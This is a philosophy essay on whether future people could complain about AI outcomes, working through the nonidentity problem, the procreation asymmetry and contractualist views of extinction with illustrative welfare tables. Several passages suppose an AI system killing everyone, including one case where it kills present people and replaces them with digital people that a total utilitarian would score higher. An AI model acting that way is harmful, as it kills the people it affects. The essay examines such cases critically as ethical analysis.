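# Future people's complaints about AI outcomes, and the limits set by nonidentity and nonexistence

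## What it takes to have a complaint about an AI outcome

In moral philosophy, a complaint is an objection that a particular person could make to an act because of what it does to that person. A farmer whose field floods because a neighbour diverted a stream has a complaint, even if the farmer never voices it. On some theories of justice, showing that an act is wrong means identifying someone it wrongs, rather than adding up the good and bad that results. These theories are hard to apply to decisions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because it is not obvious who could complain about two of the possible outcomes. AI could lead to human extinction, after which there would be no future people to wrong. It could also change society so much that the people born later would never have existed if developers and governments had chosen differently.

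Contractualism is one such theory. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that no one could reasonably reject. Derek Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, considers what follows if people can reasonably reject a principle only when its acceptance would be worse for them in some way. Failing to create happy people would then not be wrong, because it leaves no particular person worse off. Parfit notes that Scanlon did not take these claims to cover all of morality. A contractualist may therefore still think extinction is bad on other grounds. But Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism, roughly the view that we should attend above all to the very far future.

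Being born later does not in itself stop anyone from having a complaint. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass safely, the same child would have been unharmed. The child is a necessary person, meaning someone who exists whichever option we choose, so we can compare how the child fares under each. Difficulties arise with contingent people, who exist under some options but not others, because for them the comparison is between a life and no life at all.

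To make that comparison, philosophers use the idea of a life worth living, meaning a life that is good on the whole for the person who lives it. Most also think a life could contain so much suffering that it is worse than nothing. A zero point lies between the two. Philosophers don't suppose that we can measure lives exactly against it, and Parfit assumes only that one person can be much or slightly worse off than another, and that such comparisons are rough at best.

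### Making people happy and making happy people

Many complaint-based theories rest on a more general idea, which Parfit expressed as "what is bad must be bad for someone." On this view, an outcome can be worse, or an act wrong, only if it is worse for someone. To see its appeal, suppose that a couple decides not to have a child who would have been happy, and that the decision makes no difference to anyone else. No existing person is worse off, so the decision looks like a victimless crime, and so perhaps like no crime at all, as Thornley observes in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*. Thornley ultimately rejects the idea, and notes against it that the child's life could have held joy, knowledge, achievement and love, the same things that make existing lives good.

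The philosopher Jan Narveson came to the idea in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) while answering an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that we ought to promote the general happiness. Critics had said that utilitarians must have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery. In reply, Narveson imagines the king of Fervia telling his subjects that something will soon greatly increase the general happiness of the Fervians: a city of extremely happy Martians is about to join the country. Average happiness will go up, but no one who was a Fervian when the king spoke will be any happier, and Narveson thinks the king's subjects would have every reason to be unimpressed. The birth of a happy child raises the average in the same way, without making anyone happier than before, because the child did not exist before.

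In 1973 Narveson summarized this view in a slogan that philosophers still quote: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." John Broome (2005) calls it "the intuition of neutrality" and admits he shares it, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* he has also argued that it is false.

Narveson argued that there can be a duty not to have a child who would be miserable, but no duty to have a child just because it would be happy. His reason was that we comply with the duty to relieve suffering if no one suffers, and break it only if an actual person suffers whom we could have spared. Similarly, a childless couple can't break a duty to make their child happy, because they have no child. But a couple who knowingly have a child with a painful, lifelong disease break the duty to relieve suffering, because their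 child exists and suffers.

Philosophers now call this pair of claims the procreation asymmetry: we ought not to create people with bad lives, but we need not create people with good ones. The label comes from McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, who thought that common sense approves of the asymmetry. He also saw that Narveson was relying on the requirement that an act can be wrong only if there is, or will be, a complainant. This requirement can't be that every duty is owed *to* someone, because then there could be no duty to refrain from having a miserable child. A couple who kept that duty would leave no one to whom they had owed it. The asymmetry instead needs the claims that whoever breaks a duty thereby wrongs somebody, and that coming into existence can be bad for a person. Narveson had denied that conception can harm or benefit anyone. As McMahan pointed out, this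 denial explains why we are free not to have happy children, but it also leaves the miserable child with no complaint.

Parfit rejected the view that a wretched life harms the person who has it but a good life does not benefit its owner. He argued that if it can be bad for people to come into existence and suffer, even though never existing would not have been better for them, it can in the same way be good for people to come into existence and flourish. He accepted that it may matter more to avoid giving people grounds for regret than to give them grounds for gratitude, but he took this to be a difference of degree. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that the miserable child's loss falls in a future in which that child lives, while the happy child's loss, if we want to call it one, falls in a future in which that child never exists, and we may hold that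 a loss of this second kind has no moral significance. The reply is consistent, but it will mostly persuade people who already thought that a loss matters only if someone exists to bear it.

At the end of the 1967 paper, Narveson applies his argument to humanity as a whole. He asks whether a universe with people would be morally better than one without them, and answers that it would not, at least on utilitarian grounds. We may prefer a universe with people, but he regards that preference as a matter of taste.

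### The missing complainant and the complainant who has lost nothing

Parfit opens his 2017 paper with a case that tests this answer. Suppose we discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves us unable to have children, and everyone chooses it. When the last person dies, human history ends. Everyone who ever lived has had a long life of their own choosing. No one else can complain, because the descendants they might have had are merely possible people, who could have existed but never will. If what is bad must be bad for someone, nothing bad has happened. Parfit thought this conclusion deeply mistaken, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years.

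In the second kind of case, many people exist, but it is hard to find anything for them to complain about. In Parfit's 1984 example, Depletion, a community must decide whether to use up or conserve certain resources. If it depletes them, the quality of life will be slightly higher over the next two centuries than under conservation, then much lower for many centuries because people will have to find alternatives to those resources. The choice also affects who marries whom and when they conceive, and hence who is born, so after a century or two no one in the community would have existed under the other policy. The later people's lives are still worth living.

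Has Depletion been worse for them? Parfit considers two answers to the question whether we benefit people by causing them to exist with lives worth living, and regards both as defensible. If we do not benefit them, it is still not true that such a life is worse for them than never having existed. If we do, then the community that chose Depletion has done them a favour. On neither answer have they lost anything. Parfit nevertheless insists that so steep a decline in how well people live "must provide some moral reason not to choose Depletion." The nonidentity problem is the difficulty of saying what that reason is. We can state it as a set of claims, each of them plausible, that cannot all be true:

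1. An act is wrong only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist.
2. An act is bad for someone only if that person fares worse than he or she would have fared without it.
3. The people who live in the poorer centuries after Depletion would never have existed under conservation.
4. A person whose life is worth living does not fare worse than if he or she had never existed.
5. Depletion leaves no one else worse off.
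6. It is wrong to choose Depletion.

The first five claims imply that Depletion is not wrong. The clash remains if we replace "it is wrong" with the weaker "there is some moral reason against it", which is all Parfit needs. Philosophers have tried rejecting nearly every claim on the list. David Boonin accepts that acts which are worse for no one are not wrong, even when they make things go much worse, and McMahan describes an earlier essay by Thomas Schwartz as arguing mainly that we have no obligation to avoid reducing the quality of life in the further future. Utilitarians who want to maximize total happiness reject the requirement that a wrong act be bad for somebody. Other writers keep that requirement but argue that an act can be bad for people without leaving them worse off, if it violates their rights or puts them in a painful condition that counts as a harm whatever the alternative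 was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also surveys attempts to argue that the later people are in some relevant sense the same people, or that we have misjudged the chances of their existing under a better policy.

A solution to the nonidentity problem may not solve the problem of nonexistence. The inhabitants of a depleted world exist, so they can hold rights and suffer, and they might have a complaint under a theory of rights or a broader account of harm. The children whom the thousand-year generation never had would have no complaint under either. We can object to the end of human history in that case only if we accept that something can be bad or wrong without wronging anyone.

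### Narrow, wide and impersonal views

Thornley calls a view person-affecting if it implies that, other things equal, we may but need not create people who would have good lives. The usual reason for holding such a view is that what is bad must be bad for someone. Person-affecting views differ on Thornley's case in which we must create either Amy, whose life would be barely good, at a welfare level of 1, or a different person, Bobby, whose life would be wonderful, at 100. We may create Amy on a narrow view, but must create Bobby on a wide one. Someone who holds a wide view can still say that we would be free to create no one if that were also an option.

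On an impersonal view, by contrast, an outcome's value depends on the good and bad it contains, regardless of who experiences them. The simplest version, total utilitarianism, adds up everyone's welfare, and whether an increase comes from improving a life or adding one doesn't matter. This solves the nonidentity problem, but it has implications that Narveson was trying to avoid. As McMahan notes, on the total view it will normally be wrong to remain childless, and it could be better to enlarge a population even if everyone in the larger one is worse off than everyone was in the original.

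Cases like Amy and Bobby were once widely thought to refute narrow views. That is less clear now because, according to Thornley, a growing number of philosophers accept that creating Amy is permissible.

### Five outcomes of developing AI

Suppose ten people are alive today and, in any outcome with a future, a hundred people live later. There are three possible groups of later people, and no one belongs to more than one of them. Each number below is one person's lifetime welfare, with zero marking a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The numbers are only illustrative.

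In careful development, the present generation gives up some of what AI could have done for it, and later people flourish. In the degraded future, the present generation takes those benefits, and later people have good lives, but far less good than the lives other people would have had. In the miserable future, the present generation takes the same benefits, but later people have lives that are worse than nothing. In quiet extinction, people alive now live out their lives and no one is born after them, much as in Parfit's story of the thousand-year lives. In violent extinction, everyone alive is killed and no one is born afterward.

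The simplest test for complaints is comparative. A person could complain about an outcome if they exist in it and would have fared better in one of the other four, with never existing scored as zero.

| Outcome | 10 present people | Later people | Who could complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful development | 10 each | 100 people at 80 | The present people, who could have had 12 |
| Degraded future | 12 each | 100 different people at 20 | No one |
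| Miserable future | 12 each | 100 different people at −5 | The later people, who are below zero |
| Quiet extinction | 12 each | None | No one |
| Violent extinction | 4 each | None | The present people, who could have had 12 |

The complaint in the miserable row depends on how we score nonexistence, which is open to question. Parfit discusses Sam, who will either suffer for fifty years or never exist. If all harms were strictly comparative, we could not explain why creating Sam would be worse, because in the alternative there is no Sam to be better off. We can treat never existing as a life at zero, which is artificial but gives the right answer. Or we can say with Parfit that Sam's suffering is bad for him in itself, and that never existing would not have been bad for him. The hundred people at −5 have a complaint on either account.

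On the comparative test, people can object to the miserable future, but nobody can object to quiet extinction or the degraded future. This is puzzling, because either would mean forgoing a hundred lives at 80. The degraded future is a case of nonidentity, since it contains the same number of people as careful development, 110, but the later hundred are different people. They even live better than the present generation, as in Parfit's milder version of Depletion, where life after the lowering is still much better than ours is now. In quiet extinction, the obstacle is nonexistence, since there are only the original ten people.

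A utilitarian who adds up welfare does not face this puzzle, since the totals are 8,100 for careful development, 2,120 for the degraded future and 120 for quiet extinction. Anyone who starts from complaints faces a further problem, because the present generation can object to careful development, the only outcome in which later lives go very well. Present people may be obliged to bear their loss of 2 each, but that loss still counts against careful development on any view that tells us to minimise such shortfalls, as the harm minimisation view does.

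Five views offer a response. The first is that extinction wrongs only the people it kills, so violent extinction is a grave wrong and quiet extinction may be no wrong at all. The second is that only people alive now count. Narveson comes close to this in *Population and Having Children Now*, where he allows society to interfere with procreation for the sake of actual persons but not of "fancied future possible persons." The third is that a decision can wrong people who would not have been born without it, so the hundred people at 20 might have a complaint even though they have lost nothing. People who hold the fourth, the wide view, object to creating a worse-off population instead of a better-off one, so they prefer careful development to the degraded future but need not condemn quiet extinction. The fifth is that extinction is bad even if no one can complain about it, because the world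 would then lack good lives or other things of value.

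## Whether decisions about AI change who is born

In the five-outcome example, we assumed that careful development and the degraded future would contain different later people. If the same hundred people lived in both, each would have 60 less in the degraded future and so would have an obvious complaint. It therefore matters whether, and how soon, a decision about AI would change who is born.

### Why the timing of conception matters

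Parfit quotes a woman who likes to speculate about who we would have been if our parents had married other people. He says she overlooks the answer "No one". He defends the Time-Dependence Claim, which holds that a person would never have existed if their parents had not conceived them when they did.

The claim rests on the fact that each of us grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm. If the same couple had conceived even a few seconds earlier or later, a different sperm would almost certainly have fertilised the egg. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) put the number of sperm in a typical ejaculation at 200 million, and think that a delay of a few milliseconds is likely to affect which one succeeds. Parfit prefers not to rely on whether a child from the same egg and a different sperm would be the same person. He makes the weaker claim that we would not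 have existed if our parents had not conceived us within a month of the actual time, because outside that month the egg would have been different too.

On what Parfit calls the Origin View, no one could have grown from a different pair of cells. *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a rival view, on which Plato might have had different parents. On this view, if Plato's actual parents had stayed childless and another Greek couple had had a son who wrote *The Republic*, that son would have been Plato. But people who hold this view would still agree that if a couple had conceived in a different month, they would in fact have had a different child. Parfit needs only this, because his claim is about what would have happened, not everything that could have happened.

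### From a policy to a conception

Suppose a government orders AI developers to stop training more powerful models for two years. A company cancels a data centre, and an electrician who would have moved to build it stays in her home town. She never meets the man she would have married, and marries a neighbour instead. The children she would have had with that man are never born, and neither are the children the neighbour would have had with another woman. That woman marries someone else, so the change affects another household too.

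Most of the effects would be less dramatic. Couples who would have married anyway will conceive at different times because one of them works a later shift, keeps a job that an AI system would have taken over, or wants to wait until their income is steadier. Very small changes are enough to change who is born. Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. In *Persons in Prospect*, David Velleman observes that different couplings would have occurred if we had lowered our thermostats and showered less often. An AI assistant that keeps someone up for ten more minutes would have the same kind of effect.

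AI policy can also change how many people are born. A new medicine may save people who go on to have children, and an engineered epidemic may kill people who would have had them. Fertility may also change with incomes or with how much time people spend together. Parfit distinguishes Same Number Choices, which change who will live but not how many, from Different Number Choices, which change both. Real decisions about AI will nearly always be Different Number Choices. The example holds the population of the degraded future at 110 only to simplify the comparison.

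After that, the change spreads even if the policy has no further direct effect. A child who would not otherwise have existed wakes her parents at night, so any younger siblings are different people too. She also affects other people's lives when she makes friends, holds up traffic, and takes a job that someone else would have had. None of her own children would have existed without the policy. Parfit compares the growing share of such people to "ripples in a pool" and asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if no one had invented railways. He assumes, but does not calculate, that after a century or two everyone born would be someone who would not otherwise have existed.

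### How quickly the population changes

A rough calculation can test Parfit's assumption. Say that a decision displaces a conception if the child conceived would not have existed without that decision. The inputs below are assumptions, and none of them is an estimate of what a real policy would do:

- A country has 300,000 births every month, and no one enters or leaves.
- A national pause on AI development directly displaces one conception in a hundred each month. One laboratory's decision to release a model displaces one in 100,000, or three a month.
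- From birth onward, each displaced person slightly alters the days of ten other people.

We can estimate altered conceptions from altered days with a method from MacAskill and Mogensen, who assume that each person has one child on average. They conclude that an action that affects 700,000 days of people's lives has probably altered a conception. That figure seems too high. A life of 77 years contains only about 28,000 days, so on their assumption there is about one conception for every 28,000 days lived. Someone who alters ten people's days affects 3,650 days a year, and therefore displaces one further conception roughly every eight years.

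Let *s* be the share of conceptions that the decision displaces directly each month, *D* the number of displaced people so far, and *B* the number of births a month. The average number of disturbances per conception is then *m* = *s* + *D*/(96*B*). If disturbances fall at random, a share e^(−*m*) of conceptions escapes them all, and the rest are displaced. Adding each month's displaced children to *D* and repeating the sum gives these results:

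| Time after the decision | Conceptions displaced by the pause | Conceptions displaced by the release |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 1% | 0.001% |
| 25 years | 18% | 0.02% |
| 50 years | 84% | 0.5% |
| 75 years | 99% | 10% |
| 100 years | over 99.9% | 72% |
| 125 years | over 99.9% | 98% |

The release starts with a disturbance a thousand times smaller than the pause does, but it reaches each level only about 55 years later. How long the direct effect lasts also matters little. If the pause stopped displacing conceptions directly after two years, it would reach each level about twelve years later than if it had continued. The figure of three conceptions a month for the release may be far too low, because a popular assistant could easily change more than that by itself.

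The weakest assumption is that each displaced person alters the days of ten people. If the true number is five, everything takes about twice as long. A more cautious version assumes that displaced people affect who is conceived only by having children of their own. A child then escapes displacement only if both parents did and nothing disturbed the conception. If couples form at random, the share who escape after *g* generations is (1 − *s*)^(2^*g* − 1). With *s* at 1 percent, about 8 percent of people escape after eight generations, or some 240 years. For the release, the share takes about eighteen generations to fall that low. This version is surely too cautious, since people affect far more than their own families, but even under it the population is eventually replaced.

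Parfit's estimate of one or two centuries therefore looks reasonable for a large policy and not unreasonable for a small one. But in the first few decades, many of the people affected by an AI decision would have existed anyway.

### The dating rule

A decision can affect whether a person ever exists only if it comes before that person's conception, because nothing done later can change the fact that the conception happened. A later decision can still shorten or ruin the person's life, but then we can compare how the person fares with how the same person would have fared otherwise, which is all that an ordinary comparative complaint requires.

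Decisions made from now on do not raise the nonidentity problem for people already alive or conceived. The youngest of them may reach the next century without any special technology. If AI greatly extends human life, some might live for centuries, alongside people who owe their existence to decisions made today, and could complain about a bad future on their own behalf, whether or not their interests should come first.

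The rule applies separately to each decision. Imagine a woman conceived in 2100, whose parents would never have met without a reckless AI policy in 2030. She cannot say that the policy left her worse off. But if officials discover in 2101 that an AI system is doing damage and leave it running, she can complain about that, just as people can complain about whoever keeps a harmful regime going. A similar question arises about past injustices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether slavery can have made things worse for descendants who would not have been born without it, and quotes Andrew Cohen's question of how anyone could claim compensation for "a wrong that was a condition of her existence". The dating rule doesn't settle that question, but it doesn't rule out any complaint about what was done to those descendants in their own lifetimes.

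A decision made before someone's conception may have no effect on who is conceived. Parfit illustrates this with two medical programmes, only one of which a government can afford. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child they are carrying, and treat it. The second would test women who hope to become pregnant for a condition that causes the same disability but always disappears within two months, and advise those who have it to wait before conceiving. Neither programme could start for a year, so none of the children has been conceived when the government chooses. If it cancels the first programme, each disabled child could truly say, "But for your decision, I would have been normal." If it cancels the second, none of them could say this, because their parents would have waited and had different children. The government decides before conception in both cases,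 but only the second programme would have changed when children were conceived.

### A flaw that lies dormant for two centuries

Parfit thinks a decision made today could harm people in the far future who would have existed anyway. He imagines a nuclear technician who is too lazy to check a tank of buried waste. Two centuries later, the tank leaks and the radiation kills and injures thousands of people. Parfit says we can plausibly assume that the same people would have been born if the technician had done his job. They would have escaped the catastrophe, so the technician has made them worse off.

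Parfit contrasts this with a community that chooses a risky energy policy because it will raise the standard of living for two centuries. A similar catastrophe follows, but as in Depletion, the victims would never have been born without the policy, so the policy was not worse for them.

A dormant flaw in an AI system could resemble the technician's case. Suppose an engineer skips a test that would have found a fault in the software controlling a dam. For two hundred years the software, or later software that copies the fault, behaves as a sound version would have, and then the dam fails. If nothing else about anyone's life depended on the test, the people downstream have the same complaint as the technician's victims. But if running the test would have delayed the release by a week, raised the price or changed how the system answered its operators, the case begins to resemble the risky policy.

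Oddly, it is therefore easier to find someone with a complaint when a person carelessly skips a cheap check than when a whole industry knowingly takes a large risk for profit. The profits change people's lives, and therefore who is born, while the careless omission may not.

A very small disturbance would be enough to remove even the complaint about the omission. With the inputs used above, displacing a single child in the first month, with no direct effect after that, means that half of all conceptions are displaced after about 140 years, and more than 99.9 percent after two centuries. If the technician had checked the tank, he would have driven home a little later. As MacAskill and Mogensen point out, any change to the traffic slightly alters the journeys of many other people, some of whom were going to conceive a child that day. If this is right, the people whom the leak kills probably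 would not have existed if he had checked.

Parfit accepts that very many of our choices affect who is born and how many people there are. When we cannot predict the particular effects, he says, we can morally ignore them and treat the choice as if the same people would live either way. This is sensible for the technician's choice, but it is less clear why we can't say the same about the risky policy, since we cannot predict who will be born under it either. We know only that they will be different people, and if the calculation is roughly right, the same is true of the technician's choice.

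### The same tiny chance either way

Perhaps the answer depends on what people could expect at the time. The technician has no reason to think that any particular future person is less likely to exist if he checks the tank. Melinda Roberts, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the nonidentity problem, uses a similar idea to argue that many apparent nonidentity cases contain ordinary victims.

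Roberts applies her argument to a case of Gregory Kavka's. A couple signs a contract to conceive a child and give the child to a wealthy man as a slave for $50,000. The child, whom Roberts calls Harry, has a life worth living. If the couple had refused the contract and had a child anyway, that child would almost certainly have been someone else. But just before they chose, they were also extremely unlikely to conceive Harry if they signed, because they could not have guessed exactly when and how they would conceive. And no law of physics stops a couple from refusing such a contract and conceiving at the very moment they would have conceived under it. Roberts thinks we go wrong by noticing how unlikely Harry was without the contract and forgetting that he was just as unlikely with it. If his chance of existing is the same either way, and he would be free in any future where he is born without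 the contract, then refusing it has the higher expected value for him.

Applied to AI, the argument would give the hundred people at welfare level 20 in the degraded future a comparative complaint. Let ε be the chance, before the decision, that one of them will exist, and suppose it is the same under careful development. That person's expected welfare is 20ε in the degraded future and 80ε under careful development, a difference of 60ε. But even if we knew who the parents would be and on which night they would conceive, each possible child would have only about a one in 200 million chance of existing, because there are 200 million sperm. The expected loss would then be about 0.0000003.

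Greene, in *Roberts on Depletion*, agrees that our ignorance makes the chances equal, but objects that the resulting harm is too small, by many orders of magnitude, to explain why Depletion seems wrong. We could add up the expected losses of all 200 million possible children, which would bring us back to 60, but nearly all of those complaints would belong to people who never exist. A defender of Roberts might say instead that we should use expected values only to judge which choice was better for Harry, and that once he exists, we should measure his complaint by the difference between slavery and freedom. This reply is more attractive, but once Harry exists, we also know that he would almost certainly never have had the free life. It is hard to see why we should use what we know now to measure his loss but ignore it when we ask whether he lost anything.

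A possible person's chances of existing may also be unequal with and without the decision. Suppose a pause on AI development would predictably lead some couples to put off having children for ten years. A child from an egg that one of these women releases this year has a tiny chance of existing without the pause and no chance with it. So the argument works better when a decision changes the timing of conceptions unpredictably than when it shifts them in a direction we can foresee.

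### Are the later people the same people in another sense?

In *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, Wolf (2009) argues that the nonidentity problem relies on too narrow an idea of identity. If doctors changed the DNA in all of a patient's cells and nothing else, the patient would still have to pay the hospital bill. Wolf therefore doubts that a difference in genes before birth must always make for a different person. He thinks that "identity" has several meanings, that the Time-Dependence Claim is true on some of them, and that we should choose among them according to our purpose. If a will leaves money to "John and Mitzi's fourth child", the money goes to whoever turns out to be their fourth child. Wolf thinks that moral obligations can be owed to future people in the same way, as whoever comes to fill a certain position.

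On this account, the hundred people who live after the transition to AI count morally as the same population under careful development and in the degraded future. In the degraded future they have 20 when they could have had 80, so they can complain about the full loss of 60. Wolf's proposal would restore more of their complaint than any other considered here.

To support it, Wolf imagines a man who rolls boulders down a mountain for fun and crushes the foot of a hiker on the path below. The man owed it to anyone who might be on the path not to do this, even if he didn't know who that would be. But if he had left the boulders alone, the same hiker would have been on the path with an uninjured foot. The description "anyone on the path" identifies who is entitled to complain, but her complaint is about what happened to her in particular. In the degraded future, no particular person's life would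 have gone better if people had chosen differently.

Parfit had considered a similar move and compared it to a joke about a general. A general who always ends up on the winning side seems to have great military skill, until we learn that he changes sides whenever he is about to lose. Similarly, waiting to have a child may be better for "her child", but only because those words come to refer to someone else. Wolf can reply that the words should work this way when we are assigning responsibility. He chooses the broad sense of identity because he is already convinced that it makes no moral difference which people exist, as Parfit's two medical programmes seem to show. He gives anyone who doubts this little reason to adopt the broad sense.

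Places are also harder to match when the number of people differs. If a hundred people would live after careful development but two hundred would live in the degraded future, it is unclear which of the two hundred hold the places of people who would have had 80. Wolf admits in a note that such cases raise a question for his view. He says he believes it has a natural answer, but he does not give one. This is a serious gap for AI policy, since nearly every choice will affect how many people are born.

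*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) treats identity as a matter of degree. The paper is mainly about what an AI system should care about if people can copy, pause or merge it, but Hendrycks applies the same idea to human beings. On this view, your identity is a pattern of information, such as memories, values and relationships, and other people carry parts of it. Hendrycks proposes valuing an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how much of your pattern each person carries: *S* = Σ *c* · *w*, where *c* is connectedness and *w* is wellbeing. A community also has a pattern, made up of its laws, history and shared trust.

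Hendrycks regards future people as extensions of the pattern that exists now, so a community choosing between policies is choosing which branch of itself to support. Suppose present people's welfare counts in full and each later person's has weight *c*. The degraded future gives the ten present people 20 more in total and the later population 6,000 less, which counts as a loss of 6,000*c*. The community should therefore choose careful development if *c* is more than 1/300. Connectedness fades as information passes from one generation to the next, and the reason to conserve fades with it. Hendrycks accepts that we owe much less to beings a million years from now.

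If this is right, a community has a reason to avoid the degraded future even though that future would contain entirely different people. But the reason comes from the community's interest in its own continuation, and Hendrycks says that we do not need to find a victim. The people at 20 could tell us that we had failed to look after something of our own, but they would still have no complaint about what we did to them.

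## The view that extinction wrongs only the people it kills

The first of the five responses is based on the idea that nobody can complain about good lives that never happen. On this view, people who cause human extinction wrong only those they kill, hurt or frighten. If an AI system killed everyone, its makers would be responsible for the largest mass killing in history, but the absence of later generations would not make what they had done any worse.

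### Why a wrong might need a victim

When one person wrongs another, the victim can resent it and ask for an apology, and other people would have been justified in trying to prevent it. Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, treats these responses as signs of a wrong. He argues that a supposed harm cannot be what makes an act wrong if it gives a person no reason for any of them. All of these responses would be out of place in quiet extinction. The last generation could not apologise to the children it never had, and those children could not resent anything.

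Heyd (1992), in *Genethics*, argues that things can have value only for someone who values them. On his view, if there is no God, human beings are the source of all value, and it is absurd to ask to whom they could owe the continuation of the human race. This is a good reason to think that an empty universe would not be bad for anyone, but a weaker reason to think that it would be no worse than one with people in it, because people alive now can care about what happens after humanity is gone.

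A more persuasive argument is that new lives can't make up for damaged ones. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) compares two bobcat kittens. A woman holds the first in her hands and either mistreats it or leaves it to some horror. She never brings the second into existence, though it would have been happy. If both kittens' losses counted in the same way, she could make up for what she did to the first by breeding the second. Roberts doesn't think even breeding twenty kittens would make up for it.

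The same question could arise with AI. Suppose a system kills the ten present people in our example, leaving them with welfare of 4 each, and then creates a hundred happy digital people with 80 each. Total welfare is 8,040, nearly four times the 2,120 of the degraded future, where no one is killed. A utilitarian who adds up welfare would have to prefer the outcome with the killings. If only losses to people who exist can count against an outcome, the digital people's happiness does nothing to excuse the killings.

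Some philosophers look for a compromise on which failing to create a happy being matters, but less than harming one that exists. Roberts asks how much less. If twenty happy kittens don't make up for the one in the woman's hands, would thirty, or forty? This is a fair question, but it doesn't refute the compromise. We can't say how many headaches are as bad as a broken leg either, and we don't conclude that headaches count for nothing.

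### Which losses count

Roberts is answering McMahan's argument that extinction is bad. She agrees with him that merely possible people matter for their own sakes and that a happy person who never exists misses a benefit. She denies only that every such loss has moral weight. She distinguishes ordinary losses, which people bear in an outcome where they exist, such as being hit by a car, from existential losses, which people bear by never existing. Her loss distinction thesis is that a person's loss in an outcome counts against that outcome only if the person does or will exist in it.

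Behind this thesis is a more general principle, the existence condition. One outcome is worse than another, and a choice that leads to it is wrong, only if

- someone does or will exist in that outcome, and
- that person fares worse there than in some outcome that people could have brought about instead.

The outcome that would have been better for this person need not be the one we are comparing. The condition is also only a minimum. We can use it to show that an objection fails, but to show that an act is wrong we need another principle, such as that it is wrong to make people much worse off for no good reason.

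In quiet extinction, the hundred people who would have lived after careful development miss out on 80 each, or 8,000 in total. None of these losses counts, because they are all existential. In violent extinction, the same 8,000 is missing, but the only losses that count are the 80 units lost by the ten present people, who each get 8 less than the 12 they could have had. In the miserable future, the losses of the later people, who are at −5, count too, because they exist in the outcome where they suffer. Roberts can therefore keep the procreation asymmetry without denying that creating a miserable person harms that person.

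She also rejects the view that it would be better if no one had children. She thinks that, other things equal, human survival makes the world neither better nor worse. To make other things equal in our example, we have to raise present people's welfare under careful development from 10 to 12, which makes careful development exactly as good as quiet extinction. With the original figure of 10, the only losses that count are those of present people under careful development.

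Roberts calls her position restricted neutrality, and she adds the restriction because of an argument by Broome. Suppose officials could have repaired a faulty AI system after the hundred people of the degraded future were born, raising each of them from 20 to 60 without making anyone worse off. If adding happy people is always neutral, the future at 20 and the future at 60 are each exactly as good as quiet extinction, so they must be exactly as good as each other. But the same people live in both, and a hundred of them are much better off in the future at 60.

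Roberts resolves this inconsistency by saying that adding people is neutral only if no available outcome would be better for any of them. The future at 60 meets this condition, so it remains exactly as good as quiet extinction. The future at 20 doesn't meet it, and since it is worse than the future at 60, it must also be worse than quiet extinction.

This avoids the contradiction, but it implies that a hundred people who live better than anyone alive today would make the world worse than if no one had been born, just because somebody could have done more for them. Almost every real life could have gone better if somebody had acted differently, so hardly any real future would count as neutral. Roberts suggests a looser restriction, which ignores improvements that could come about only through a morally impermissible outcome. This would help if the only way to give later people more was to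 rob someone else, but not if officials had simply neglected a repair, as in the example.

### What a contractualist can object to

Scanlon's contractualism leads to a similar conclusion by another route. To test an act, we take a principle that would permit it and ask how each person would fare if everyone could act on that principle. People may reasonably reject the principle if it burdens them heavily and no one would bear a comparable burden under some alternative. They have to object on their own behalf; it isn't enough that the principle would make the world worse. We also compare objections one person at a time, so many small burdens do not add up to outweigh a large one.

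Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, applies this approach to four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

1. Millions of people who could have lived would never be born.
2. Civilisation would end, and with it all rational life.
3. People alive at the time would die or be in pain.
4. People would also suffer psychologically, in several ways.

She concludes that a contractualist can accept only the last two. The first reason fails because people who are never born have no lives for a principle to burden. We can owe a justification to future people who will exist, even though we don't know who they are. The second fails because a loss to the universe is not a burden on anyone in particular. If people alive today would grieve over the end of science or music, they can object to that grief, but their objection falls under the fourth reason.

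Civilisation could also end while people survive. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, and adds that people might lose their intelligence by becoming too dependent on technology. The species would live on without complex language, art or scientific discovery. A contractualist could object to this more easily than to quiet extinction, since the people who lost their ability to reason would be victims.

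Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that Finneron-Burns assumes that never existing cannot harm merely possible people. If it can, she has to explain why they have no standing to reject a principle. But even if this objection succeeds against her, it does not refute Roberts, who grants that never existing is a loss but gives that loss no moral weight. To answer both, a critic has to show that never existing is a loss and that this loss matters morally.

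In our example, all ten present people could reject a principle that allowed AI developers to bring about violent extinction. Extinction would kill each of them, leaving them with 4 instead of 12, and the developers would give up far less by stopping. But because the test compares people one at a time, violent extinction fails it for the same reason that a single killing does. A contractualist can add that violent extinction wrongs more people, but the test does not determine how much worse that makes it.

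Quiet extinction is different, because the present people have 12 each and no one could give them more. A principle forbidding it would have to require someone to have children. People who did not want children could object to that requirement on their own behalf, but no one could object to quiet extinction on behalf of children who would never exist.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Human extinction includes both the process of going extinct and the permanent state of being extinct that follows. People experience the process, which may involve terror, pain and early death. On the view that extinction wrongs only the people it kills, everything objectionable about extinction lies in that process.

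This view still leaves a great deal to object to. More than eight billion people are alive, and if each would otherwise live for about another forty years, an AI system that killed them all would deprive them of more than 300 billion years of life. People who knew they were the last could not take comfort in their children or in rebuilding, as survivors of ordinary disasters can. A company must not put everyone's life at serious risk without their agreement, and explaining why requires no theory about future generations.

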